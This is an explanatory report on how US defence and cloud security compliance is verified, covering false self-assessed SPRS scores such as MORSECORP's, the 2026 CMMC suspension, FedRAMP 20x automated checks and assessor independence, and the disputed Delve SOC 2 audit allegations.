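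### A posted score of 104 and a real score of −142

A March 2025 settlement showed the limits of this check. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. According to the US Justice Department, the company posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it the score was really −142. The company did not correct the score in SPRS until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena about its security.

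An officer who looked up the company in August 2022 would have found a score less than two years old. The officer would have followed the rule and still relied on a false pass. This could have happened without automation bias, because the officer's task was only to check that a score existed.

A very small test of the controls would probably have exposed this error. A score of −142 means the company had lost 252 of the 313 possible points. The three-point and one-point requirements total only 93 points, so at least 159 of the lost points must have come from five-point requirements. The company therefore fell short on at least 32 of the 44 five-point requirements. If an assessor had picked three of the 44 at random and tested them properly, the chance of finding at least one failure would have been more than 98%.

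The same test is much less likely to catch a modest exaggeration. If a company posts 110 but has missed two five-point requirements, its correct score is 100. A test of three five-point requirements would find a failure only about 13% of the time. Spot checks can therefore catch companies whose scores are wildly wrong, but an assessor who wants to know whether a score is correct has to check every requirement.

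The MORSECORP case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit, and other contractors have since faced similar allegations. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The department alleged that the companies had lacked security plans for long periods between 2018 and 2024, had not fully implemented required controls and had submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege that a cyberattack had resulted.

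The threat of such penalties gives companies a reason to score themselves honestly, but a lawsuit may end years too late to help an officer who needs to choose a supplier this month. MORSECORP's false score stayed in SPRS for more than two years, and the settlement came almost two years after the correction.

### New clause numbers in 2026

Some DFARS numbers in older guidance are out of date. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, rewrote much of the DFARS in late 2025 and early 2026. It used class deviations, which tell contracting officers to use new text instead of the published regulation. The security company Summit 7 noted in *The End of SPRS Scores Sort Of* (2026) that these changes had not gone through formal rulemaking.

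The consultancy Redstone GCI lists the main changes for the security score in *SPRS Self Assessment Requirements Remain for CMMC Despite DFARS Overhaul Changes*: the department eliminated provision 252.204-7019, which told bidders about the assessment, and renumbered clause 252.204-7020 as 252.240-7997. The renumbered clause no longer mentions Basic assessments, according to the law firm MSLaw. Summit 7 says that from 1 February 2026 contractors no longer had to post Basic scores under the old provisions.

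Self-assessment continues under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A contractor subject to CMMC posts its status in SPRS and confirms every year that it still complies. The officer now verifies that the bidder has the required status, but a self-assessed company's status still depends on its own judgement.

The rules on risk assessments may have changed as well. Subpart 204.76 is still in the published regulation, but the Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* includes a revised Part 204 dated 3 February 2026. It also includes new versions of Parts 208, 209, 212, 213, 215 and 216, to which the 2023 rule had added instructions about SPRS. An officer should check the deviations before relying on the older wording. A bidder should start with the invitation to bid, since GAO based its 2025 decisions on a notice in the Air Force's invitation.

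### Independent assessment under CMMC

CMMC was supposed to make the department rely less on companies' own scores. It has three levels, and the level a contractor needs depends mainly on the information it handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, meaning non-public information about a contract | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
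| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an independent assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110 plus 24 more | The government, after an independent Level 2 assessment |

Level 1 is pass or fail, while Level 2 uses the 110-point scale. For a conditional Level 2 status, the CMMC rule requires a score of at least 88. Any requirements left unfinished must be worth no more than one point each, with a partial exception for encryption, and the company has 180 days to finish them. A company that misses four five-point requirements would score 90 but would not qualify, because a high total cannot make up for the most serious gaps.

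At Level 2, the contract determines whether the company may assess itself or needs a certificate from an independent assessor. The assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests controls. The contracting officer still checks only the status in SPRS, but someone competent has reviewed the evidence behind it. This uses scarce expertise better than asking each officer to judge network security, and several buyers can rely on the same assessment.

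The assessment also has limits. The contractor pays the assessor, who may want to be hired again. A certificate lasts three years, and the contractor can change its systems during that time. The contractor itself provides the annual confirmation that covers this period.

### Where the CMMC phases stand

The department planned to introduce these requirements in four phases. It suspended the second phase and all later milestones on 13 July 2026, four months before the second phase was due to start, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

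| Phase | Planned start | Main requirement | Position going into December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Independent certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 2027 | Level 3 certification | Suspended |
| 4 | 2028 | All CMMC requirements in all applicable contracts | Suspended |

US Department of Defense memoranda placed the CMMC milestones "in abeyance until further notice", according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026).

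The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) instructs contracting officers on how to carry out the suspension. They must amend open invitations to bid as soon as practicable. For existing contracts, they must remove the suspended requirements before the government next extends the contract, or at the next scheduled administrative change. Some contracts may therefore still contain a certification requirement for a time. Contractors must still meet NIST SP 800-171, although the department has suspended the independent check of their compliance.

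The department's main argument was cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More* reports that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs an independent assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two figures cover comparable companies, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the independent assessor. Most of the cost would then come from meeting and documenting the requirements, which the suspension leaves in place.

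Actual prices vary widely. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and an outside assessor. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that suppliers also complained about long waits for assessors. A qualified small company could lose work because no assessor was free, just as it could if an assessment wrongly failed it.

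The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave another reason in September, arguing that compliance is a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". This is true of any certificate, but at least as true of a self-assessment, where the company also marks its own work. Her point is a better argument for more frequent testing than for removing the outside assessor.

The department set up a task force to review the programme and collected more than 1,100 written responses. According to Davies, over half of the respondents favoured a pause and some reform. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force proposed short- and medium-term steps in October. Witnesses at the November hearing asked for more accurate marking of CUI. If officials mark a whole package of drawings as CUI when only one page is sensitive,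 every subcontractor that receives it may have to protect the whole package. Better marking would reduce the number of companies that need an assessment without making the assessment easier to pass.

For now the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors have posted seriously overstated scores, and officials can fully assess 50 contractors a year. Choosing at random, they would find five of the 100 on average. They would find more by choosing companies with suspicious scores, such as a small company that reports 110 soon after it first handles CUI. A few random assessments would still be useful, because a company with a plausible false score would otherwise never expect one.

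Large contractors can also demand certificates from their own suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey by Redspin, a company that performs CMMC assessments. Only 23.3% of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5% had not decided. Redspin benefits if companies continue to buy certification, and its respondents may be unusually interested in the subject. Still, a subcontractor may need an independent assessment to keep its customer, even though the government would accept a self-assessed score.

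## Independent checks of automated evidence in FedRAMP 20x

The suspension of CMMC's independent assessments left the Defense Department relying mostly on suppliers' own scores. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies cloud services for US government agencies, still uses independent assessors. On its new route, called 20x, companies replace much of the written description of their security with automated checks, and assessors test both the security and the checks.

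On the older route, Rev5, a company writes a security plan, hires an assessor and finds an agency willing to sponsor it. Teuscher (2025) writes in *Automating the RMF* that the plan often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages or more. Teuscher led several submissions in the first 20x pilot, so knows the process well but is not neutral. FedRAMP (2025) reported that final authorisation was taking more than a year and only just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

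FedRAMP launched 20x in March 2025. Companies can apply through 20x without a sponsor, which FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) describes as a way to attract smaller and younger companies.

### Key Security Indicators and persistent validation

A Key Security Indicator is a statement about security that a cloud service provider must show is true. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes statements that the provider logs and monitors changes to its service and that it tests its ability to recover from incidents. Each provider chooses how to measure each indicator, so two providers can report on the same one with different data and thresholds.

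In May 2026 FedRAMP cut the number of indicators from 60 to 46, mostly by moving ten administrative indicators into its ordinary rules and merging four about training into one. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) warns that the short list does not mean there are few requirements, because more than 150 other rules also apply.

Persistent validation means checking the indicators repeatedly instead of once a year. FedRAMP argues that changing a system and then waiting for a later audit to review the change takes too long and costs too much. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to validate at least once every three months anything that machines cannot check, which could include whether staff follow the procedure for responding to an attack.

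The pilot rules set two limits for machines and software, seven days and three days. Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes*, a page from a compliance software vendor, gives the limit for Class C as three days. FedRAMP's classes run from A, the entry level, to D, and Class C roughly matches the old "moderate" level. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires Class C providers to report up to a year of daily data for each indicator, where they have it.

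If an engineer turns off a protection the day after a yearly audit, the problem might go unnoticed for almost a year on the older route, whereas a check that runs every three days should find it that week. But this works only if the check covers the right systems. If an account is missing from the check's list, all of the roughly 120 runs a year will miss it.

### Following one indicator from data to result

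FedRAMP used to have a separate indicator for multi-factor authentication, but now covers it in the indicator for passwordless sign-in. Under that indicator, providers use secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. A code sent by text message does not resist phishing, because a user can type it into a fake website and the attacker can pass it on to the real one. A physical security key that follows the FIDO2 standard responds only to the genuine site. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers such keys as one way to meet the indicator.

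In a hypothetical example, a provider has 400 staff accounts in its main directory. Every night a program copies the list of accounts and the ways each user can sign in. A query then counts the accounts with a passwordless method or a security key, and finds 392, or 98%. The provider has set its threshold at 98%, so the dashboard shows green.

However, the provider keeps another 25 accounts, for contractors, in a separate directory that the program does not read. Only five of those 25 meet the requirement. The correct result is 397 ÷ 425, or 93.4%, which is below the provider's own threshold. The query's arithmetic is correct, and running it more often would produce the same false pass.

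*Approaching FedRAMP 20x Assessments*, FedRAMP's 2026 guidance for assessors, lists seven questions for tracing an important result from beginning to end. The table below rewords each question and gives a fault it might reveal in the example.

| Question | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Which systems, accounts and data should the check cover? | The contractors' directory is missing |
| Where does the original data come from? | The program reads an old spreadsheet instead of the live directory |
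| How does the data reach the check, and what changes on the way? | The program drops accounts marked "inactive", although some still work |
| Which code, thresholds and human decisions lead to the result? | The query counts people who own a security key but can still sign in without it |
| Which results count as a failure? | The provider accepts 98%, even if the other 2% are administrators |
| How does the provider notice a failed check, and what does it do about it? | After losing its connection, the dashboard keeps showing yesterday's green |
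| Does the final report keep the result and its context? | The report shows "green" but not the 98% or the number of accounts |

FedRAMP warns assessors not to rely on the dashboard alone, because it can show green even when accounts are missing, the inventory is incomplete, a connection between systems is faulty or a manual step never happened. For example, if an employee is supposed to add contractors' accounts by hand each month and stops doing so, the dashboard can stay green.

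FedRAMP stated in its description of an earlier certification label, which it has since replaced, that a 20x package "always accurately reflects the service's current status". This claim is much harder to defend, and FedRAMP's own guidance explains why it was too strong.

### Testing the check as well as the security

FedRAMP divides the assessor's work into verification, which establishes whether the provider has put in place what it documented, and validation, which establishes whether the measure works. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives the example of a firewall, where the provider first shows that the firewall has rules to block certain traffic and then that it is blocking that traffic. For multi-factor authentication, an assessor could read the sign-in settings and then try to sign in to a test account with only a password.

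The assessor must review the measures at a technical level, which can include reading code, and may not review only documents or screenshots. A screenshot proves only what a dashboard showed at the time of capture. The pilot rules were stricter and barred assessors from relying on screenshots and other static output, except when testing the process that produces them.

FedRAMP also wants assessors to test whether automated checks run on schedule, cover everything they should and give the same result when the facts are the same. For procedures that people carry out, the pilot rules required assessors to find out whether staff followed the written procedure, not just whether one existed.

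A sound check can produce a red result. If the provider added the contractors to its query and the result fell to 93.4%, the check would have improved even though the dashboard had turned red. FedRAMP tells assessors to distinguish between a sound check that has found a weakness and an unsound check whose result can't be trusted. Providers must also treat both the problems they find and failures of the validation process as vulnerabilities, so they should repair a broken check even if the security it measures is sound.

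If providers lost their certification over any red result, they would have a strong reason to choose easy thresholds. Teuscher tells companies to aim for an accurate, continuous assessment instead of a perfect score. The 2026 rules allow a provider with no measure for an indicator to explain the reason and the risk to customers. This makes it easier to be honest, but a company that wants to sell to agencies may still expect them to prefer a rival whose dashboard shows fewer red results.

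Assessors test the checks only periodically. Class C providers must have an independent assessment of every indicator at least once a year. If an engineer changes a query a month after the assessment, the provider could report results for eleven months from code that no assessor has tested. An agency can reduce this risk by asking when the provider last changed the query and whether anyone outside the engineering team reviewed the change.

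### Who reviews what

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Provider | Chooses the measures, runs the checks, reports the results and answers for their accuracy |
| Assessor | Tests the security and the checks, and reports findings, failures and disputes |
| FedRAMP | Reviews the provider's package and the assessor's findings, and decides on certification |
| Agency | Decides whether the service is secure enough for its own use |

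Assessors used to recommend whether FedRAMP should authorise a service. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, they no longer do so when a provider applies to FedRAMP directly, but FedRAMP expects them to take part in its review and explain their findings. *FedRAMP 20x Assessment*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, adds that the provider alone is responsible for the accuracy of everything it submits.

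Removing the recommendation may reduce the human equivalent of automation bias, in which an official follows an expert's verdict without reading the evidence. FedRAMP's reviewers have to form their own view from the individual findings. But they still see the provider's results, and a page of green indicators can influence them just as a recommendation would.

The final decision stays with the agency because the same weakness can matter more for one service than for another. An agency might accept the 28 unprotected accounts in the example for a service that publishes maps, but reject them for one that stores medical records. The monitoring rules in FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) help agencies use current information that providers share, but leave decisions about risk to each agency. An agency skips that decision if it treats certification as approval for every use.

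### Advice and independence

FedRAMP wants assessors and providers to work together early, while there is still time to fix unclear evidence. For example, an assessor who notices that a query omits contractors can tell the provider, who can correct it before the final report. This departs from older practice, and for the second pilot FedRAMP waived the related requirements of A2LA, which accredits assessors.

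Assessors may give advice that improves security or makes the checks and reports clearer, unless it is likely to compromise the objectivity of the assessment. They may not promise that a provider will pass if it builds something in a certain way. FedRAMP also tells them not to design a provider's solution and then certify their own work. An assessor may therefore tell a provider that its query leaves out contractors, but may not write the new query and then confirm that it works. Many cases will be less clear, such as when an assessor explains in detail how to repair a query and may later be reluctant to find fault with the repair.

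Under FedRAMP 20x, the provider includes the assessor's findings in its Security Decision Record, which it keeps up to date. A separate assessment report is not required. The findings may appear beside the provider's own claims on the same platform, but the provider may not change their meaning, and the assessor must check that it has not done so. Without these rules, an agency could read the provider's claim twice and think that an independent person had confirmed it.

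The pilot rules required providers to include the assessment results "without modification", but the 2026 rules allow changes to formatting and presentation. This is practical, but a provider could put a serious finding where few people will read it without changing its wording. Assessors' overall summaries must include failures and disputes, which makes this harder. An agency with doubts can also ask the assessor for the original findings.

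None of these rules removes the assessor's financial incentive to please the provider. As under CMMC, the provider hires the assessor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

### What the pilots found

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Level | Low | Moderate |
| Submissions | 26 complete packages | 14 qualifying submissions |
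| Progress | 13 reviewed during the pilot | First cohort authorised on 6 March 2026, six more providers by 27 April |
| Automation | As much as possible | At least 70% of indicators |

FedRAMP reviewed only half of the first pilot's packages on time. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* attributes this to unexpectedly high demand. A government shutdown then delayed the remaining reviews. The submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing", a predictable result of letting each provider design its own measurements. FedRAMP also concluded that independent assessment would have to change entirely, because assessors were used to checking one control at a time against a minimum standard.

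The largest group of submissions in the first pilot came from makers of compliance tools. FedRAMP (2025) named Vanta, a compliance software vendor, among the first four companies to receive a pilot authorisation. Such companies already know how to automate evidence, so their success does not show that an ordinary software company would find the process as easy. Teuscher needed only one or two full-time engineers, but already had AI tools and evidence from earlier audits.

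The 70% requirement for the second pilot comes from AWS. If it applied to all 60 indicators in use before the reduction, a provider had to automate 42 and could check the remaining 18 in other ways. Teuscher cites a long-term goal of 80% or more. Neither percentage measures the quality of the automated checks, since the faulty query in the example would count towards both.

Participants in the second pilot also had more support than FedRAMP could easily give thousands of providers. FedTech reports that the pilot's first three providers, all of which had succeeded in the first pilot, each received five to six hours with FedRAMP's leadership before submitting their packages.

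FedRAMP (2026) found that several practices shortened its reviews of these submissions, including clearly defining what counts as a failure, showing the assessor's comments next to the provider's results, and having the assessor review the code behind the checks. The last practice is encouraging because it also makes the assessor's review deeper. A FedRAMP reviewer who can see that an assessor has read and tested a query does not have to work out alone what it does.

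The pilot also left assessors unsure how deeply and how widely to test. The seven questions in the 2026 guidance resolve part of this, but the guidance also calls for tracing "important" validations from end to end, and assessors have to judge which ones those are.

### Speed and depth

That judgement will largely determine how long an assessment takes. If an assessor needs one working day to trace an indicator through all seven questions, tracing all 46 would take more than nine weeks, while tracing the ten most important would take two. The assessor must also check every other applicable rule. FedRAMP concedes that this expands the work considerably, but expects most rules to be quick and simple to assess. An assessor who has quoted a fixed price has an incentive to judge as many rules as possible to be simple.

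The rules are difficult to read. Schellman, an assessment firm, describes rules that refer to other rules, which refer to still more, and advises companies to load them all into a language model or a compliance tool. If the tool omits a rule, the provider and an assessor who uses the same tool may both miss it. Someone should compare the tool's checklist with the published rules before an assessment begins.

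In a blog post quoted in FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, FedRAMP acknowledged that 20x had "at times felt overwhelmingly fast" to many people, especially in government. It replied that the first Class A certification had come more than 17 months after it announced 20x. This fairly answers the complaint that FedRAMP introduced the programme too quickly, but it does not address how thoroughly anyone reviews a particular service.

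A better defence is that the old reviews were slow but not always deep. Coalfire's *RAMPCon 2025*, an assessment firm's account, describes the programme office's comments on packages as mostly about documentation rather than how companies had implemented technical controls. This is one firm's impression, and an assessment firm may welcome fewer reviews of its work. But if it is right, FedRAMP can drop many of those comments without making any service less secure.

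The greater risk may be that agencies use pilot-certified products without reading their 20x packages, which would skip the last human review in the process. In May 2026, most agencies had not reviewed a 20x package, and FedTech reported that many were unsure what to do with one. In November FedRAMP claimed that agencies were already using pilot-certified products widely, but admitted that it lacked the data to show it.

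Neither of FedRAMP's pilot recaps gives the rate of errors that assessors found in providers' results, nor does Teuscher. Even a low rate would matter. If 3% of green results were wrong and the errors were independent, a provider with 46 green indicators would have about a 75% chance of at least one false pass.

FedRAMP could collect this figure fairly easily by counting how often an assessor disagreed with a provider's result, since the Security Decision Record must contain the independent findings in machine-readable form. But the final record may omit errors that the provider corrected during the assessment, and early cooperation makes such corrections more common, so assessors would need to log each error when they find it. A blind recheck of some green results, like the one in the 500-supplier example, would help FedRAMP estimate how many errors assessors miss.

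### The programme in late 2026

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, opening 20x to cloud services generally. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that providers can adopt the rules voluntarily until they become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and that Rev5 remains available until 11 June 2027.

In early November, the AI company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification under these rules. Seven services had Class A certifications, and nearly 100 products had begun the certification process. Twelve services had Class B certifications from the pilots, and more than a dozen, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had Class C certifications from them. According to FedRAMP (2026), its public list of certified services has distinguished pilot certifications from full ones since 21 October. No service had a Class D certification on the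 20x route, though FedRAMP had published proposed requirements for a pilot.

An agency should not assume that every 20x certification involved the same testing. For Class A, FedRAMP (2026) accepts an existing assessment under another framework, such as an accountant's SOC 2 report. If a company qualifies this way, the reliability of much of its security evidence depends on how carefully the original assessor worked.

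## The Delve allegations and the auditor's role in SOC 2

Private buyers commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report, as proof of security. FedRAMP also accepts the report as evidence for its entry-level class. In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged that Delve, a compliance software company, had written auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms had signed them. Delve denies this.

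### How a SOC 2 examination should work

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2 examinations, and only an independent certified public accountant (CPA) may issue the opinion. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Every examination includes security, and the company chooses which of the others to add.

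| Part of the report | Who writes it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor's report | Auditor | The scope of the examination and the opinion |
| 2. Management's assertion | Company | A signed statement that the report's description of the company is accurate |
| 3. System description | Company | Its services, technology and security measures |
| 4. Controls and tests | Company lists the controls, auditor writes the tests and results | What the auditor tested and found |
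| 5. Other information | Company | Anything else useful, such as why a control failed |

Compliance software can do much of the preparation. Suppose one control is that every new employee signs a confidentiality agreement, and the company hired 40 people during the year. The software can collect the agreements and list the employees. The auditor should compare the list with another record, such as the payroll, to see whether anyone is missing, then pick perhaps ten employees and read their agreements. Even an honest examination can miss a problem. If four of the 40 never signed, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 30% of the time.

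In a Type I SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company had suitably designed controls in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. For Type I, the auditor might check that the company has a standard agreement and a procedure for collecting it, but only Type II requires the sample of new employees.

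A podcast from the Journal of Accountancy explains why a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report has no pass mark, and an auditor can give a favourable opinion even if some tests failed. The report lists those failures so that readers can judge how serious they are. A buyer who records only that a supplier "has SOC 2" treats the opinion as a pass/fail score and ignores the test results.

### From a leaked spreadsheet to a public dispute

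Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days. The company raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The publication describes Delve's accusers as anonymous former customers who compared notes.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, traces the dispute to late December 2025, when an unidentified sender told hundreds of Delve's clients by email that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was public and that the reports were fraudulent. A few days later, Kaushik told clients that human error had exposed a document linking to draft audit reports. He called the other claims false and assured them that their reports were still valid.

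On 18 March 2026 the group published a post alleging that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions. It also alleged that audit firms signed the reports without checking them. The post's author admits that their own company adopted such minutes. Becoming "compliant" through Delve took that company about four hours plus two hours per employee, and doing the work properly later took more than 200 hours.

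Delve disputed the allegations on 20 March. Inc. reports that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. According to the blog Development Corporate, Delve called itself an "automation platform" and said it gives templates to auditors and does not generate reports. The blog also reports that Accorp, the audit firm named on hundreds of the leaked drafts, denied any affiliation with Delve.

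Three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. On 3 April the founders published a video in which Kaushik said the anonymous authors had used "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. The founders described the source as a malicious attacker, not a whistleblower.

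On 4 April, Delve said it had not commented earlier because of "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations", although it had published a response in March. Infinity Compliance reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Kocalar described this as parting ways. Delve offered all its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which security experts try to break into a system. A repeat audit by an independent firm could show whether the original reports were false, but the offer itself doesn't prove that they were.

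### What the leaked reports show

DeepDelver searched 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for a sentence about security software and found it in 493, the best-known figure in the allegations. Two other phrases, both oddly worded, appeared in 492 and 493 of the reports. Almost all the reports therefore shared some text, but the sentence about security software is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from the system description, which the client is supposed to provide.

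Delve's explanation could account for this, because two companies that use the same cloud provider and password rules can honestly describe them in the same words. A template becomes a problem when a client signs it without checking that it is true. The post's author says their company never installed the security software mentioned in its description.

The auditors' tests are harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and in every one the auditor's section said that the same four controls could not be tested because the company had reported no security incidents, made no significant changes to key roles and lost no customers. Suppose each company independently had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for the three months, which is generous. The chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be about two in a million.

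One of the four results does not fit its control, which is that the company has cybersecurity insurance. The stated result is that the control's effectiveness could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, but an auditor can check for insurance by reading the policy.

The one report without the shared sentence also supports the allegation. That client had written its own detailed description, but DeepDelver found the same controls and auditor's conclusion as in the other reports. A template for company descriptions would not explain why those parts matched.

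However, the leaked documents were drafts. A result such as "No exceptions noted" might be harmless in a draft if the auditor later did the test and corrected the text. DeepDelver replies that some drafts contained results before the client had supplied a signature or a description. It also claims that the final reports for every client in the spreadsheet differed from the drafts only in the auditor's digital signature, but it shows comparisons for only a few.

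Even identical final reports would not prove that nobody tested the controls, since an auditor could test them and find the prepared wording correct. That explanation is hard to believe for the insurance result. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence because they should record who tested what and when.

Development Corporate later described leaked screenshots of an internal Delve tool called "Selin's Report Generator". If the screenshots are genuine, they contradict Delve's claim that it does not generate reports. However, an auditor could still do the testing for a report that the tool drafts.

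The accusers' reliability is mixed. They are anonymous and openly hostile to Delve, and some of their arguments are weak, such as treating audit firms' virtual US offices and Indian staff as signs of fraud. An auditor's location matters if Delve promised clients a US-based firm, as the group alleges, but it does not show whether the auditor tested anything. But the author also admits to having stayed silent when Delve's software gave the company's customers untrue answers, and such an embarrassing admission makes the account somewhat more credible. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, considers the allegations specific enough to take seriously but has not verified them.

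| Question | Allegation | Reply | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Delve expose draft reports? | Yes, hundreds | Kaushik acknowledged that a document with links to drafts was public | Both sides agree on the exposure |
| Did the reports share text? | Yes, almost all | Delve attributed the similarities to standard templates | Both sides agree, but explain it differently |
| Did Delve write the auditors' results? | Yes, before auditors saw evidence | Delve says it provides templates and does not generate reports | Disputed |
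| Did auditors sign without testing? | Yes | Delve says the reports are valid, and Accorp denies any affiliation with it | Disputed |
| Did Delve invent evidence? | Yes, including minutes and employee checks | Delve rejects the allegations as fabricated or out of context | Disputed |

### Lawsuits over a related breach

Delve soon faced legal claims over a data breach at Mercor, which provides training data for AI. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a major breach. Attackers had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a software tool whose maker had used Delve for compliance.

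Bloomberg Law describes a proposed class action accusing Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM of negligently failing to protect the personal information of workers and job seekers. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists another suit, filed in California on 1 April, that names only Mercor.

These cases may never settle the dispute about SOC 2. To win against Delve, the claimants would probably have to show that proper compliance work would have prevented the breach. A court could reject that argument without deciding whether any auditor had tested the controls. None of these accounts includes a court ruling or a regulator's finding on the SOC 2 allegations, which remain unproven.

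### What AICPA rules require of auditors who use platforms

An auditor may use evidence that a platform has collected, but remains responsible for the tests and the opinion. DeepDelver cites AT-C section 205, an AICPA standard, as requiring the auditor to be independent in fact and appearance and not to take on management's responsibilities. The group also quotes section 315, but that section covers examinations of compliance with requirements such as laws or contracts, not SOC 2 examinations.

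Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms rely too heavily on SOC platforms without applying the professional judgement the standards require. He said auditors must stay competent, objective and independent whatever tools they use, and must design each engagement around the client's risks.

In the example of the 40 new employees, the auditor may download the agreements from the platform but must decide whether the list is complete and which agreements to read. If the platform also chooses the sample and writes "No exceptions noted", the auditor's only remaining task is to sign.

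An auditor's independence also depends on where its income comes from, because a firm that gets most of its clients from one platform risks losing them if it reports too many problems. According to DeepDelver, Delve told the author's company that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. The group also says that a contact offered it a SOC 2 and an ISO 27001 audit together for less than $2,000. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work on both. The assessment firm Coalfire calls the alleged conduct extreme but argues that the case should make people look harder at the cheap end of the market.

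The AICPA has responded mainly by changing peer review, in which an accountant from outside a firm examines a selection of the firm's engagements. Its Peer Review Board has been monitoring firms that produce many SOC 2 reports using third-party platforms. According to the compliance company CertPro, new guidance encourages reviewers to examine several SOC 2 engagements at such firms and to look at how the firms use templates and automation.

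Looking at several engagements matters because a copied report can seem sound on its own. A reviewer who compared ten of the leaked Type II reports would soon notice that apparently none of the ten companies had lost a customer. But reviewers also need to see the working papers, since a dishonest firm could vary the wording of its reports without testing anything.

The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until mid-January. Better criteria would help honest auditors but would make no difference where nobody tests the controls.

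### Why a false signature is not automation bias

If the allegations are true, the auditors supplied their names and licence numbers without examining the evidence. They had the authority to reject a report, and perhaps the competence. A buyer who asked only whether a qualified person had approved the report would have been correctly told yes, but would not have learned whether that person had reviewed the evidence.

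An auditor who sells signatures doesn't need to believe the software's output and will sign a report whether or not it is true, so this would not be automation bias.

Hiding the score or warning about errors may help an honest reviewer, but neither will stop someone who is paid not to look. Stopping them requires the risk of being sued or losing a licence, and checks by people the audit firm does not choose or pay.

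An honest auditor can also approve a false report because the evidence is false. DeepDelver examined a different audit firm's report on a Delve client and found that the firm had written tests specifically for that client. But the report still relied on the standard board minutes, and DeepDelver assumes that the auditor was misled. Interviewing a board member about the meeting could have exposed the problem even if a closer reading of the minutes did not.

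Identical reports alone can't show which of these things happened. An investigator would need to know when the auditor opened the evidence, what the auditor asked the client, and who wrote each result. An auditor who spent two days on the file but trusted a misleading dashboard probably needs better procedures, while one who never opened the file should not be issuing opinions.

Companies that bought from Delve's clients may have made the more ordinary mistake of relying on an auditor's signature instead of reading the report. DeepDelver reports that quite a few large companies ticked a box without ever looking at the report of the author's company. The effect was like automation bias, even though they were relying on a human signature.

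### What a buyer could have checked

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable for them. A buyer who received one of the disputed reports could have found several warning signs by reading it, even without hundreds of others to compare it with.

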